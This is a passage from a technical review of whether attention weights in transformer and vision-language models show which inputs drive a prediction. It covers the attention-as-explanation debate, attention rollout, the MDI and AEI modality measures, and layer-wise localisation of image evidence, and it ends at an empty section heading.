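Researchers argued over what attention weights explain before vision-language models of this kind existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models in which a recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM, reads the words and produces one hidden state for each. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these states, and an output layer makes the prediction from it. In one respect this is a favourable case for attention as an explanation, because the hidden states affect the prediction only through this average.

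Their first experiment compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted it. The weights agreed with these measures much better when each hidden state held only its own word. With the LSTM, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from about zero to 0.49 across tasks that included sentiment, medical records and question answering. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.79.

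"Attention is not Explanation" also changed the attention weights while holding the hidden states fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. A search usually found very different weights that kept the prediction within a small margin of the original. For one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste", but its score stayed at 0.01 when the attention was moved to "was". Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception. When a record did point to diabetes, moving the attention changed the prediction, probably because a few specific words indicated the diagnosis.

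Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They pointed out that a model computes its attention with parameters learned together with all its others, whereas Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those parameters and searched for new ones separately for every text. Also, even if another set of weights gives the same answer, the original set can still be *an* explanation, though not the only one.

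Their experiments show what a fair comparison would need. They first trained models with uniform attention, which did almost as well as the ordinary models on two news datasets (F1 scores of 0.960 against 0.964, and 0.934 against 0.942). Such tasks can't show much about attention because the models hardly need it. They also retrained each model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied little on film-review sentences, but on records without a diabetes diagnosis it varied so much that the adversarial weights looked less remarkable.

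Next, they trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention could not move as far from the original as in Jain and Wallace's separate searches. Finally, they tested whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. A small network that sees each word in isolation classified the texts using a fixed set of weights. The table gives its F1 scores.

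| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (sentiment) | IMDb (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the best guide on three of the four tasks and nearly tied on anaemia. They fell on words that carry information about the label, while the substitute weights mostly did not. This is good evidence that attention is not arbitrary, but it does not show that the LSTM model's own prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves concluded that the existence of adversarial models should give pause to anyone who wants one faithful account of a prediction. They distinguish such an account from a plausible one,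 which only has to make sense to a reader. A claim about modality reliance has to be faithful, since it concerns what would happen to the answer if the image changed.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test to the final attention layer only. They asked whether its weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that enter it, regardless of what those states contain. In classifiers that attend to sentences, they deleted the sentence with the highest weight and renormalised the remaining weights. The decision changed for 9–14% of texts, compared with 2–5% when they deleted a random sentence. The highest weight was therefore informative, but most decisions stayed the same without that sentence.

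They also deleted hidden states one by one until the decision changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by the gradient with respect to that weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer deletions for more than half of the texts. In models without an encoder, where no state contains information from its neighbours, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Like the encoder comparison of Jain and Wallace, this suggests that mixing between positions is a large part of the problem. By the last layer of a vision-language model, 31 layers have already mixed the positions.

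These models are much smaller and simpler than LLaVA and do not process images, so the numbers do not apply to it. The dispute still bears on the worked example, where very different attention weights also lead to the same answer. This is partly because a transformer's hidden state reaches the output whatever the last layer attends to.

### Following attention back to the input

If "car" holds image information at the last layer, the weights of earlier layers should show where it came from. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to trace this, called attention rollout. At each layer, it averages the attention matrix $W^\ell$ over heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the part of the hidden state that stays in place. It then multiplies the layers together:

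$$A^{\ell} = 0.5\,W^{\ell} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A^{L} A^{L-1} \cdots A^{1}$$

The last position's row of $R$ estimates every input token's share. In the first layer of a two-layer model, suppose "car" puts 0.8 of its attention on the image and 0.2 on itself, while the final colon and the image tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the colon puts 0.9 on "car" and 0.1 on the image. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix halves these weights and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself. In the colon's row of $R$, the image then gets 0.05 directly and 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 through "car", for a total of 0.23. "Car" gets 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27, and the colon keeps 0.5. Excluding the colon's own 0.5, the image's share is 46%, compared with 10% from the last layer alone.

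Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with a blank and ranked the words by how much this worsened the prediction. Raw attention from the classification token correlated with this ranking at 0.69 in the first layer, about zero in the middle layers and 0.29 in the last. Rollout's correlation rose steadily to 0.71 in the last layer. For a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews, they compared both measures with gradients instead, and rollout raised the last-layer correlation only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.13.

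Rollout tracks where attention could have carried information but doesn't identify that information. It ignores the value vectors and the MLP blocks, and its equal mixing with $I$ assumes sizes that nobody measures. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not for the exact course of the hidden states. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout also gives the same estimate whichever class has the highest score, so it cannot separate evidence for "red" from evidence for "blue".

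The causal mask adds a difficulty for models like LLaVA. Every later position can attend to early tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout will favour those tokens unless the researcher corrects for it. Image tokens usually come early, so uncorrected rollout could exaggerate the image's part, while last-layer attention can understate it. *AtMan* (2023), which introduces a method that changes attention and records the effect on the output, also tests rollout on a generative model that takes images. Rollout produced strong artefacts at the last two image patches, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask. In locating objects, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for AtMan.

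Chefer and colleagues introduced a family of methods in 2021 that make the tracing specific to an answer. Like the saliency score of Wang and colleagues, the version for models with two modalities multiplies attention weights by gradients, but it uses the gradient of the chosen answer's score instead of the loss. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and accumulates the result from the first layer to the last:

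$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{m} \max\left(0,\ w^{\ell,m} \odot \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial w^{\ell,m}}\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{\ell} R$$

$R$ starts as the identity matrix, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the worked example, with the lead of "red" as the score, the gradient is 1.0 for the weight on "car" and 0.5 for the weight on the image. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.9 and 0.05, exactly what each source added to the score. The gradient thus depends on the size and direction of the value vector and, in a real model, on the effect of the MLP that follows. The gradient is zero for last-layer rows that aren't used to compute the output.

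However, at the last layer alone, those products still assign 95% of the attention term to text. Only accumulating them over layers can shift some of that share to the image, and this relies on the same kind of approximation as rollout. Setting negative products to zero also hides evidence against the answer, and a gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a weight, not the effect of removing an image. The table compares what the three corrections take into account.

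| Missing from the last-layer share | Vector length | Rollout | Gradient-weighted relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in earlier layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of later MLP blocks | No | No | Approximately |
| Size of the value vector | Yes | No | Approximately |
| Direction, for or against the answer | No | No | Only evidence in favour |
| Image information held by text positions | No | Approximately | Approximately |
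| Exclusion of unread rows | Only if the researcher selects the last row | Yes, in the last position's row of $R$ | Yes |

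## How the modality verdict changes with the layer and the normalisation

An image usually has many more tokens than a question, so it can receive most of the attention while each of its tokens receives very little. Whether text or image "dominates" therefore depends on whether a researcher compares total attention or attention per token. It also depends on the layer, and changing either choice can reverse the result for the same model.

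### Two measures of attention per token

Wu and colleagues used two measures to compare text with images, video and other inputs. Let $A_{\text{text}}$ and $A_{\text{image}}$ be the total attention on each modality, and $n_{\text{text}}$ and $n_{\text{image}}$ the numbers of tokens. The Modality Dominance Index (MDI) and the Attention Efficiency Index (AEI) are:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_{\text{text}}/n_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{image}}/n_{\text{image}}}, \qquad \text{AEI} = \frac{A_{\text{text}}/(A_{\text{text}}+A_{\text{image}})}{n_{\text{text}}/(n_{\text{text}}+n_{\text{image}})}$$

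The MDI divides the attention on an average text token by the attention on an average image token. The AEI divides text's share of the attention by its share of the tokens. For both, a value above 1 means that text receives a larger share of the attention than its share of the tokens.

In the invented example from the first section, two image tokens together receive 0.35 of the attention and three text tokens together receive 0.65. The MDI is (0.65/3)/(0.35/2) = 1.24, and the AEI is 0.65/0.6 = 1.08. If the same 0.35 were spread over 576 image tokens, the MDI would be 357, although the split between the modalities would be the same. When each modality receives half of the attention, the MDI equals the number of image tokens per text token.

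Wu and colleagues measured attention from the tokens the model generates, averaged over all heads and over two layers at a time. They rescaled the weights so that those on the input sum to 1, which leaves out attention to earlier parts of the reply. The table gives their results for images on MMMU-Pro questions.

| Model | MDI, first two layers | MDI, middle two | MDI, last two | AEI, first two layers | AEI, middle two | AEI, last two |
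|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.26 | 21.12 | 33.10 | 1.42 | 10.86 | 14.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.84 | 54.96 | 26.03 | 2.82 | 21.88 | 13.95 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 9.33 | 92.21 | 24.46 | 6.15 | 60.43 | 14.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.91 | 8.07 | 15.63 | 1.55 | 2.92 | 3.36 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.27 | 3.78 | 28.39 | 3.91 | 2.99 | 2.59 |

The last pair of layers is 27–28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 63–64 in the 32B version, 79–80 in the 72B version and 31–32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

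### The last layers can reverse a ranking

In every model Wu and colleagues tested, the MDI is higher in the last two layers than in the first two, which fits their summary that text dominance typically intensifies in deeper layers. Between the middle and the last layers, however, the MDI falls by more than half in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and by almost three quarters in the 72B version. Across all ten pairs of models and benchmarks they tested, which include video, audio, time series and graphs, the MDI rises between those layers in six and falls in four.

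The order of the three Qwen models by MDI also depends on the layer. In the first and middle layers, the 7B model has the lowest MDI and the 72B model the highest, and in the last two layers this order is reversed. Larger models therefore appear to favour text more when judged by the middle layers, but not when judged by the last ones.

The AEI shows no such reversal. At the last two layers, it is nearly the same for all three models and slightly higher for the 72B model. The two indices differ partly because the AEI reaches a maximum when text receives all of the attention, whereas the MDI has no upper limit. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, with an average of 117 text tokens and 576 image tokens, that maximum is 5.9. From the middle to the last layers of that model, the MDI nearly doubles, while the AEI rises by only 15%.

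### Most of the attention, and very little per token

Wu and colleagues also report total attention for three of these models. The table shows the percentage that falls on the image.

| Model | First two layers | Middle two layers | Last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.1 | 65.2 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.5 | 40.5 | 28.4 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 28.5 | 45.3 | 52.6 |

In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the image receives most of the attention, but an average text token receives 33 times as much as an average image token. Which modality dominates therefore depends on whether attention is measured in total or per token. The contrast is larger for video. In VideoLLaMA3-7B, the video receives 50.9% of the attention in the last two layers, but the MDI is 157.53. There are about 154 video tokens per text token, so a nearly even split of attention produces an MDI of that size.

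Neither the image's share of attention nor the MDI has an obvious neutral point. If LLaVA-1.5-7B spread its attention evenly over all input tokens, the image would receive 83% of it, which is almost exactly its share in the first two layers. The high share in those layers can therefore arise without any preference for the image. An even spread would also give an MDI of 1, but nothing suggests that a model which uses both modalities well should attend to every token equally. A short question may need a lot of attention per word, while a photograph of a car on a street contains many patches of road and sky that may need little.

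For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an MDI of 33.10 with 54.4% of attention on the image implies roughly 40 image tokens per text token (33.10 × 0.544/0.456). This is approximate because Wu and colleagues averaged over questions of different lengths before taking the ratio. Their average counts, 3,584 image tokens and 118.6 text tokens, give a ratio of about 30.

The count of 3,584 image tokens is doubtful. Wu and colleagues resized each image to at most 1,280 blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, and Qwen2.5-VL turns each block into one token, so an image should produce no more than 1,280 tokens. They give the same count of 3,584 for videos, and it is also the length of this model's hidden states. They also describe two biology questions, one with an MDI of 2.3 and 54% of the attention on the image, and the other with an MDI of 7.1 and 28%. Both pairs of figures imply fewer than three image tokens per text token.

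If the real token count were 1,280, the late MDI would be about 12 instead of 33, and with fewer tokens it would be even lower. The size of the Qwen values is therefore uncertain, but the changes between layers are more reliable because the same count applies at every depth within a model. The reversed ranking also holds if all three Qwen values contain the same mistake, because dividing each MDI by the length of that model's hidden state (3,584, 5,120 and 8,192) doesn't change the order of the models at any depth.

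Kimi-VL's MDI rises from 2.27 to 28.39 in the main results, but the average attention per token in the same paper gives ratios that fall with depth, from about 8.5 to 3.9 to 2.8. The AEI and the total attention agree with the falling ratios. Attention probably moves towards the image in this model, while it moves towards the text in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so a rule that late layers favour text would not fit both models.

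### Adding and removing tokens

Wu and colleagues tested how much the number of tokens matters by repeating the non-text part of the input five or ten times and leaving the text unchanged. They did this for speech, time series and graphs, but not for images. The copies added no new content, yet the MDI in the last two layers rose each time.

| Model and input | Original | 5 copies | 10 copies | 10 copies, if total shares had stayed the same |
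|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B, speech | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 | 11.6 |
| ChatTS-14B, time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 | 35.2 |
| GraphGPT-7B, graphs | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 2.0 |

On the MDI, the graph model changes from strongly favouring graph tokens to slightly favouring text tokens. But the graph's share of total attention, calculated from the reported token counts, rises from 14% to roughly 20%.

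Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to dilution, in which attention spreads more thinly over redundant tokens. But simple dilution inside one head would not cause this rise. Suppose a head gives 0.6 to one text token and 0.4 to one graph token, for an MDI of 1.5. If we add nine exact copies of the graph token with the same score before the softmax, the text token's weight falls to 0.13 and each graph token's to 0.087. The ratio is still 1.5, because the softmax shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

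Something else must therefore contribute, possibly the copies' different positions, which can change their scores, or changes that earlier layers have already made to the hidden states. Averaging over heads can also raise the MDI by itself, since the copies hardly affect a head that attends almost only to text but do affect other heads. The observed values lie between those expected if the scores stayed the same and those expected if the shares did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repetition may disturb position encodings, so the test does not isolate redundancy perfectly, but it shows that the MDI can cross 1 without any new information in the input.

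In LLaVA-1.5-7B, randomly dropping 90% of the image tokens lowered the MDI in layers 31–32 from 15.63 to 3.49. Choosing which tokens to keep with FasterVLM, a method that ranks patches by attention inside the vision encoder, lowered it to 3.46. Accuracy was 33.23% with all tokens, 30.29% after random removal and 33.70% with FasterVLM. The two reduced versions therefore have almost the same MDI but differ by more than three points in accuracy. The FasterVLM version is about as accurate as the one with all tokens, although its MDI is much lower.

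In layers 1–2, FasterVLM lowered the MDI from 1.91 to 0.77, so the modality that receives more attention per token changed there as well. In the last two layers, the MDI moved closer to balance, but the model attended to the image less overall. Converting the MDIs back into totals puts the image's share of attention at about a quarter before FasterVLM removed image tokens and an eighth afterwards.

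### Opposite trends in the same model

*Seeing but Not Believing* reports that attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B moves towards the image with depth, while Wu and colleagues' MDI results suggest that it moves towards text. *Seeing but Not Believing* measures relative attention per token, which is the average attention on one type of token divided by the average over the whole input. A value of 0.6 for image tokens means that they receive, on average, 60% as much attention as input tokens overall. If the input contains only text and image tokens, the value for text is the AEI. Dividing it by the value for the image gives the MDI, so the two studies measure nearly the same thing.

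They also agree that a text token receives more attention than an image token in every layer. But *Seeing but Not Believing* finds that the emphasis on text is strongest in the early layers and that the image receives relatively more attention later. It interprets this as the model processing the question before the image.

A third measurement of the same model, from *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (Liu and Wu, 2026), gives a different impression. Liu and Wu measured the share of attention that text gives to the image in 500 samples from LLaVA's training data. With the layers numbered from 0 to 31, the share was 0.68 at layer 0, 0.07 at layer 4 and about 0.04 after layer 18. They took this to suggest that the model has little use for further image processing in the deep layers.

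| | Wu and colleagues | *Seeing but Not Believing* | Liu and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Text against image, per token | Each modality against the input average, per token | Total share on the image |
| Attention comes from | Generated tokens | The position that predicts the next token | Text tokens, positions not specified |
| Layers | Three pairs | All 32 | All 32 |
| Change with depth | Towards text | Towards the image | Away from the image, mostly in the first few layers |

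**Layer range.** Layers 1–2 are an unusual starting point because they come before the steep fall in attention to the image that Liu and Wu found. *Seeing but Not Believing* describes layers 6–11 as giving little attention to the image and layers 16–26 as focusing on relevant parts of it. Suppose the MDI is 2 in layers 1–2, 30 in layers 6–11, 8 in layers 16–17 and 15 in layers 31–32. The 30 is invented, but the other values are close to what Wu and colleagues measured. Comparing the first and last pairs would then show growing text dominance, while comparing layers 6–11 with layers 16–17 would show a move towards the image. Both findings would be correct, so the apparent contradiction may come largely from the choice of layers.

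Different token positions can use the image at different depths. In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 four solved examples followed by a new question. Each example showed a group of objects with one odd one out, and its label named the shape or colour that made that object different. Attention from the labels to the odd object in their own pictures peaked in the middle layers. The last token of the prompt barely attended to those labels and objects until the late layers.

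With the same input and the same middle layers, attention from the labels suggests heavy use of the example pictures, while attention from the last token suggests almost none. A single curve for "text-to-image attention" would mix the two. This pattern resembles the gathering and extraction that Wang and colleagues described for text-only models, although here the last token also attends to the pictures in late layers. These shifts may occur at different depths for a typical question about one photograph, because it has no solved examples.

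If Liu and Wu average over all text positions, the average could also include system-prompt tokens that precede the image. The causal mask prevents these tokens from attending to the image, so they would add zeros at every layer. The average may therefore understate what the last position receives from the image.

**First token and system prompt.** A single text token that receives a lot of attention can greatly change the MDI. In the earlier example, a sink in the system prompt receives 0.6 of the attention, the question 0.3 and the image 0.1. With 39 question tokens and 576 image tokens, the MDI is 130 if the sink counts as text and 44 if the researcher leaves it out.

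The studies may differ in which tokens they count as text. *Seeing but Not Believing* describes early layers as focusing on the text of the question. Wu and colleagues report 34.8 text tokens per prompt for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a video benchmark, but only 14.1 for VideoLLaMA3-7B on the same benchmark. A system prompt and chat template could account for the gap of about 20 tokens. If their count includes the template for only one model, the two models' MDIs are not strictly comparable.

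Rescaling the weights can also make attention to the image look larger. Suppose a generated token gives 50% of its attention to earlier words of the reply, 36% to the text of the prompt and 14% to the image. Leaving out the reply, as Wu and colleagues did, raises the image's share to 28% of the remaining attention. This may be one reason their figure for the last two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 28.4%, is about seven times the 4% that Liu and Wu report for the deep layers. The two studies also used different questions and measured attention from different token positions, so it is not clear how much each difference contributes.

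Averaging over heads can hide a head that attends mostly to the image. At the last of 40 layers in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Liu and Wu found an average image share of 0.219, but about 0.80 in the head that attended most to the image. The average is much higher than the 0.04 in the deep layers of the 7B model, so late attention would look different even between the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

### Neighbouring layers

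The layer profiles of Gemma-3 suggest another reason not to rely on one layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* ranked layers by how well their attention separates image patches containing the relevant evidence from the rest. In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, the best four were layers 17, 19, 21 and 23, with none of the even-numbered layers between them. In the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B, the best seven ranged from layer 35 to layer 58, mostly with gaps between them.

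These scores measure where attention falls within the image. A layer can pick out the right patches while giving the image a small share of its total attention, so the scores do not establish that Gemma-3 alternates between layers dominated by text and layers dominated by the image. They do show that neighbouring layers can treat the image differently. If the shares also alternated, adjacent layers would give different verdicts, and averaging two of them, as in the MDI table, would hide the difference.

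### Counting the vectors as well as the weights

The MDI counts all attention weight equally, regardless of how much the value vector adds to the hidden state. If text tokens on average added half as much per unit of weight as image tokens, an MDI of 33 would correspond to a contribution ratio of about 16. Kobayashi and colleagues found short vectors for sinks and common words in BERT, which makes such a correction plausible, but its size in vision-language models could vary from layer to layer.

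Wei and colleagues found that weighted attention built up through the middle and deeper layers, then dropped late in the network. They show this pattern for two images and report almost identical patterns for all 50 they selected at random. A researcher who looked only at the end of the network would therefore miss the layers where attention changed the most.

The hidden states changed in a similar way. Wei and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between image and text states rose in the first few layers, dipped between about layers 3 and 10, rose again and then fell near the end. They interpret the final fall as the model shifting from combining the modalities to preparing its output. Similarity can change for reasons other than an exchange of information, so this is weaker evidence than the weighted attention. But on both measures, the last few layers differ from the late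 layers just before them.

In Jha and Kim's pruning test on TextVQA, the benefit of weighting by the value vectors also depended on the layer. The table compares accuracy after they removed 75% of the image tokens at three of the 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. With all tokens, accuracy was 48.64%.

| Layer at which they removed tokens | Chosen by attention | Chosen by contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
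| 5 | 42.56 | 46.70 | 4.14 |
| 12 | 47.05 | 48.40 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 47.38 | 48.38 | 1.00 |

Raw attention was a much better guide at layer 12 than at layer 5. But removing tokens does less damage at later layers whatever the method. Keeping evenly spaced tokens, for example, gave 32.98% at layer 5 and 37.87% at layer 16. The improvement at layer 12 may therefore reflect both better attention weights and less need for the image tokens. Jha and Kim call layer 16 "late", although it is in the middle of the network, and they did not prune near layer 32.

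Their score also ranks image tokens only against each other. To find out whether text or image contributes more at a given layer, a researcher would have to compute the vectors for the text tokens too, add the vectors within each modality, and then measure the length of each sum. Adding up the lengths instead would exaggerate the contribution of a modality whose vectors partly cancel out.

### Resolution and the choice of layers

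The number of image tokens also depends on the resolution. *Diagnosing the Curse* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argued that this makes per-token measures indicate extreme text dominance where there is none. In Qwen2.5-VL, an image of 112 by 112 pixels becomes 16 tokens and one of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024. With 100 text tokens and attention split evenly between the modalities, the MDI would be 0.16 at the lower resolution and 10.24 at the higher. The verdict would change from image to text with the same split.

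He and colleagues propose an alternative, Depth-wise Stratified Modality Dominance (DSMD), which groups inputs by their number of tokens and analyses attention within each group, so that long inputs are not compared directly with short ones. They report that, in tests on Qwen2.5-VL over this range of resolutions, DSMD removed the artificial divergence and reflected the point at which more pixels stopped helping.

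Unlike repeating tokens, raising the resolution can add real detail, such as the letters on a distant sign, so some of the change in attention may be a response to that detail. Grouping by token count keeps the number of tokens from driving the result, but it cannot separate the effect of extra detail from a change in how the model divides its attention.

DSMD also combines the layers differently. He et al. argue that the existing practice of summarising a few layers hides the real pattern, and they weight layers by accuracy to identify those that drive correct predictions. This avoids assuming that the last layer matters most. However, a layer's attention can correlate with correct answers without causing them, for example when easy questions produce both a clear attention pattern and a right answer. Blocking attention at that layer would test more directly whether it matters.

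## Whether late attention finds the right part of the image

Attention shares and MDI show how much attention the image receives, but not which patches receive it. For the question "What colour is the car?", attention to the car is better evidence that the model used the photograph than attention to the road. Several studies find that attention in the second half of the network often falls on the part of the image that holds the answer. This finding is the strongest observational argument for using late attention as evidence.

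### Scoring attention against human-marked evidence

*Seeing but Not Believing* tested this on VisualCOT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the part of each image that supports the answer. The questions came from four sets, which cover text in photographs (TextVQA), scanned documents, receipts and infographics. The researchers labelled a patch as evidence if it overlapped a box. At each layer, they took the attention from the position that predicts the first answer token, averaged it over heads and computed the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC-ROC in the label-word study:

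$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P^+|\,|P^-|} \sum_{i \in P^+} \sum_{j \in P^-} \mathbb{1}[a_i > a_j]$$

Here $P^+$ is the set of evidence patches, $P^-$ is the set of all other patches, and $a_i$ is the attention weight on patch $i$. The term $\mathbb{1}[a_i > a_j]$ is 1 if the evidence patch has the higher weight and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen other patch, so chance is 50%.

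Suppose the photograph has two patches on the car, with weights of 0.08 and 0.03, and three on the road, with weights of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. The car patch has the higher weight in five of the six car–road pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. The image attention share is 0.19. If all five weights were ten times smaller, the share would fall to 0.019, but the AUROC would still be 83%.

### The best layers differ between model families

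In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, while layers 16–26 of 32 concentrated on small regions that matched the boxes. The researchers ranked each model's layers by average AUROC on 100 TextVQA examples and kept the top 10%, rounded up. The table lists these layers and the AUROC on all four question sets for different choices of layer. The last-layer scores come from VAR, an earlier method that highlights the patches with the most attention in the final layer.

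| Model (number of layers) | Best layers | AUROC, first half | AUROC, second half | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | 14, 15, 17, 19 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 70.8 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (40) | 13–16 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (28) | 18, 22, 24 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 75.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (64) | 49–53, 55, 56 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 79.1 |
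| Gemma-3-4B (34) | 17, 19, 21, 23 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 51.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B (62) | 35, 37, 40, 41, 47, 53, 58 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 58.2 | 81.2 |

The second half of the network scores higher than the first half in all six models, which supports the general claim about deep layers. But the last layer is not among the best layers in any of them. In the LLaVA models, the best layers are in or near the middle third, and in the 13B version all four are in the first half. The best layers in the Qwen models are closer to the output, while Gemma's recur at intervals.

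Always using the last layer would therefore give maps of very different quality across models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the last layer is well above chance, though ten points below the best layers. In Gemma-3-4B, it ranks the patches barely better than chance, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B, it scores slightly below the first half of the network.

The last-layer scores are approximate, because VAR turns the attention into a two-level mask and the researchers also denoised and smoothed it. If they scored that mask instead of the raw weights, some of the gap comes from the processing. They chose the best layers on TextVQA, one of the four test sets, but the advantage is just as clear on the other three. On receipts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 80.4 with the best layers and 65.5 with VAR.

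The case for last-layer attention is somewhat stronger in newer models. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered passages of text as images and asked questions about them. In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, attention to the evidence rose from about the middle of the network and stayed high through the last layer. They measured localisation with NDCG, a ranking score that reaches 1 when every evidence patch comes first. The second half of the layers scored higher than the first on all four datasets, but the gap varied. On Natural Questions, the second half scored 0.606 and the first half 0.439 in Qwen3-VL-8B, while in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking the scores were only 0.468 and 0.455.

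### Whether the question directs the attention

A model can achieve a high AUROC without searching for the answer. If a photograph contains a single sign, the sign may attract attention whatever the question. In *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning*, Sun, Deng and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 500 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair were about different objects in the same image, such as a boat and the grass. The boat was the target for one question and the distractor for the other.

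In each of the early layers, the 128 image tokens with the most attention covered similar shares of the target and the distractor. Towards the middle layers, the top 128 covered more of the target and less of the distractor, and in later layers they covered less of both. In the boat example, the tokens with the most attention were nearly the same for both questions at layer 7, differed clearly at layer 14 and differed less again in later layers.

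This counts against the last layer, but Sun and colleagues averaged attention over all the question tokens. Most of those tokens can hardly affect the answer in late layers, so their attention could lose focus even if attention from the last position, which predicts the answer, stays focused. *Seeing but Not Believing* and Zeng and colleagues measured attention from that last position, which may be one reason they found more focus in later layers.

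The best layer also depended on the question. Layer 14 was the best fixed choice, but it localised the target best for only 22.8% of the 1,000 questions. The 128 tokens with the most attention in that layer covered 61.3% of the target on average, compared with 66.2% for the best layer for each question and 56.5% for a layer drawn at random from layers 8–24. To choose a layer without knowing where the target is, Sun and colleagues compared attention under the actual question with attention under "What is shown in this image?" and took the layer where the two differed most. This raised coverage to 64.1%.

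The aim was to save computation by pruning image tokens. With 11.1% of the tokens kept, choosing the layer for each question preserved 97.3% of the full model's performance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 98.7% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which both have 32 layers. Using the best fixed layer for every question did less than one percentage point worse in each model.

They also trained a small network to predict a layer's attention before the language model runs, so that they could prune tokens at the start. With 64 tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, predictors trained on layers 11, 14 and 24 preserved 96.6%, 96.4% and 96.5% of performance. A late layer was therefore as useful for pruning as a middle one. However, pruning is an easy test to pass, because the evidence only has to be somewhere among the remaining tokens.

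LASER, a method from Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Cropping*, uses a similar comparison to decide where to crop an image. It runs the model with and without the question and scores each head by how much attention the question adds:

$$\mathrm{VAQ}_{\ell,m} = \left\lVert \max\left(0,\ a^{\ell,m}_{\text{question}} - a^{\ell,m}_{\text{no question}}\right) \right\rVert_2$$

The two vectors $a$ hold head $m$'s attention to every image patch at layer $\ell$. If a sink patch has a weight of 0.06 in both runs, it contributes zero. If the question raises the weight on the car from 0.01 to 0.05, the car contributes 0.04. LASER averages this score over the highest-scoring heads and selects the layer with the highest average.

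On POPE, where the questions only ask whether an object is present, the method chose layer 14 for most questions. It chose later layers more often on TextVQA and on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and outside knowledge. In one example, which asked for the number on the last runner, the model attended to a conspicuous but irrelevant region at layer 14 and to the correct runner at layer 20. However, a high VAQ shows only that the question changed the attention, which may still have moved to the wrong place.

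Zhu and colleagues used RefCOCO, which pairs descriptions of objects with boxes, to check where attention fell. In LLaVA-1.5, 28.3% of the attention to the image fell inside the correct box at the fixed layer, compared with 41.8% for LASER's map. LASER's map uses a different layer and also subtracts the no-question attention, so the gain does not come from the choice of layer alone. Their test on TextVQA separates the two changes. LLaVA-1.5 answered 42.8% of questions correctly without cropping, 47.3% with a crop based on the subtracted map at layer 14, and 49.3% when the layer was chosen for each question. Qwen-VL's figures were 60.4%, 62.5% and 64.3%. Choosing the layer for each question added about two points in each model.

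### Right region, wrong answer

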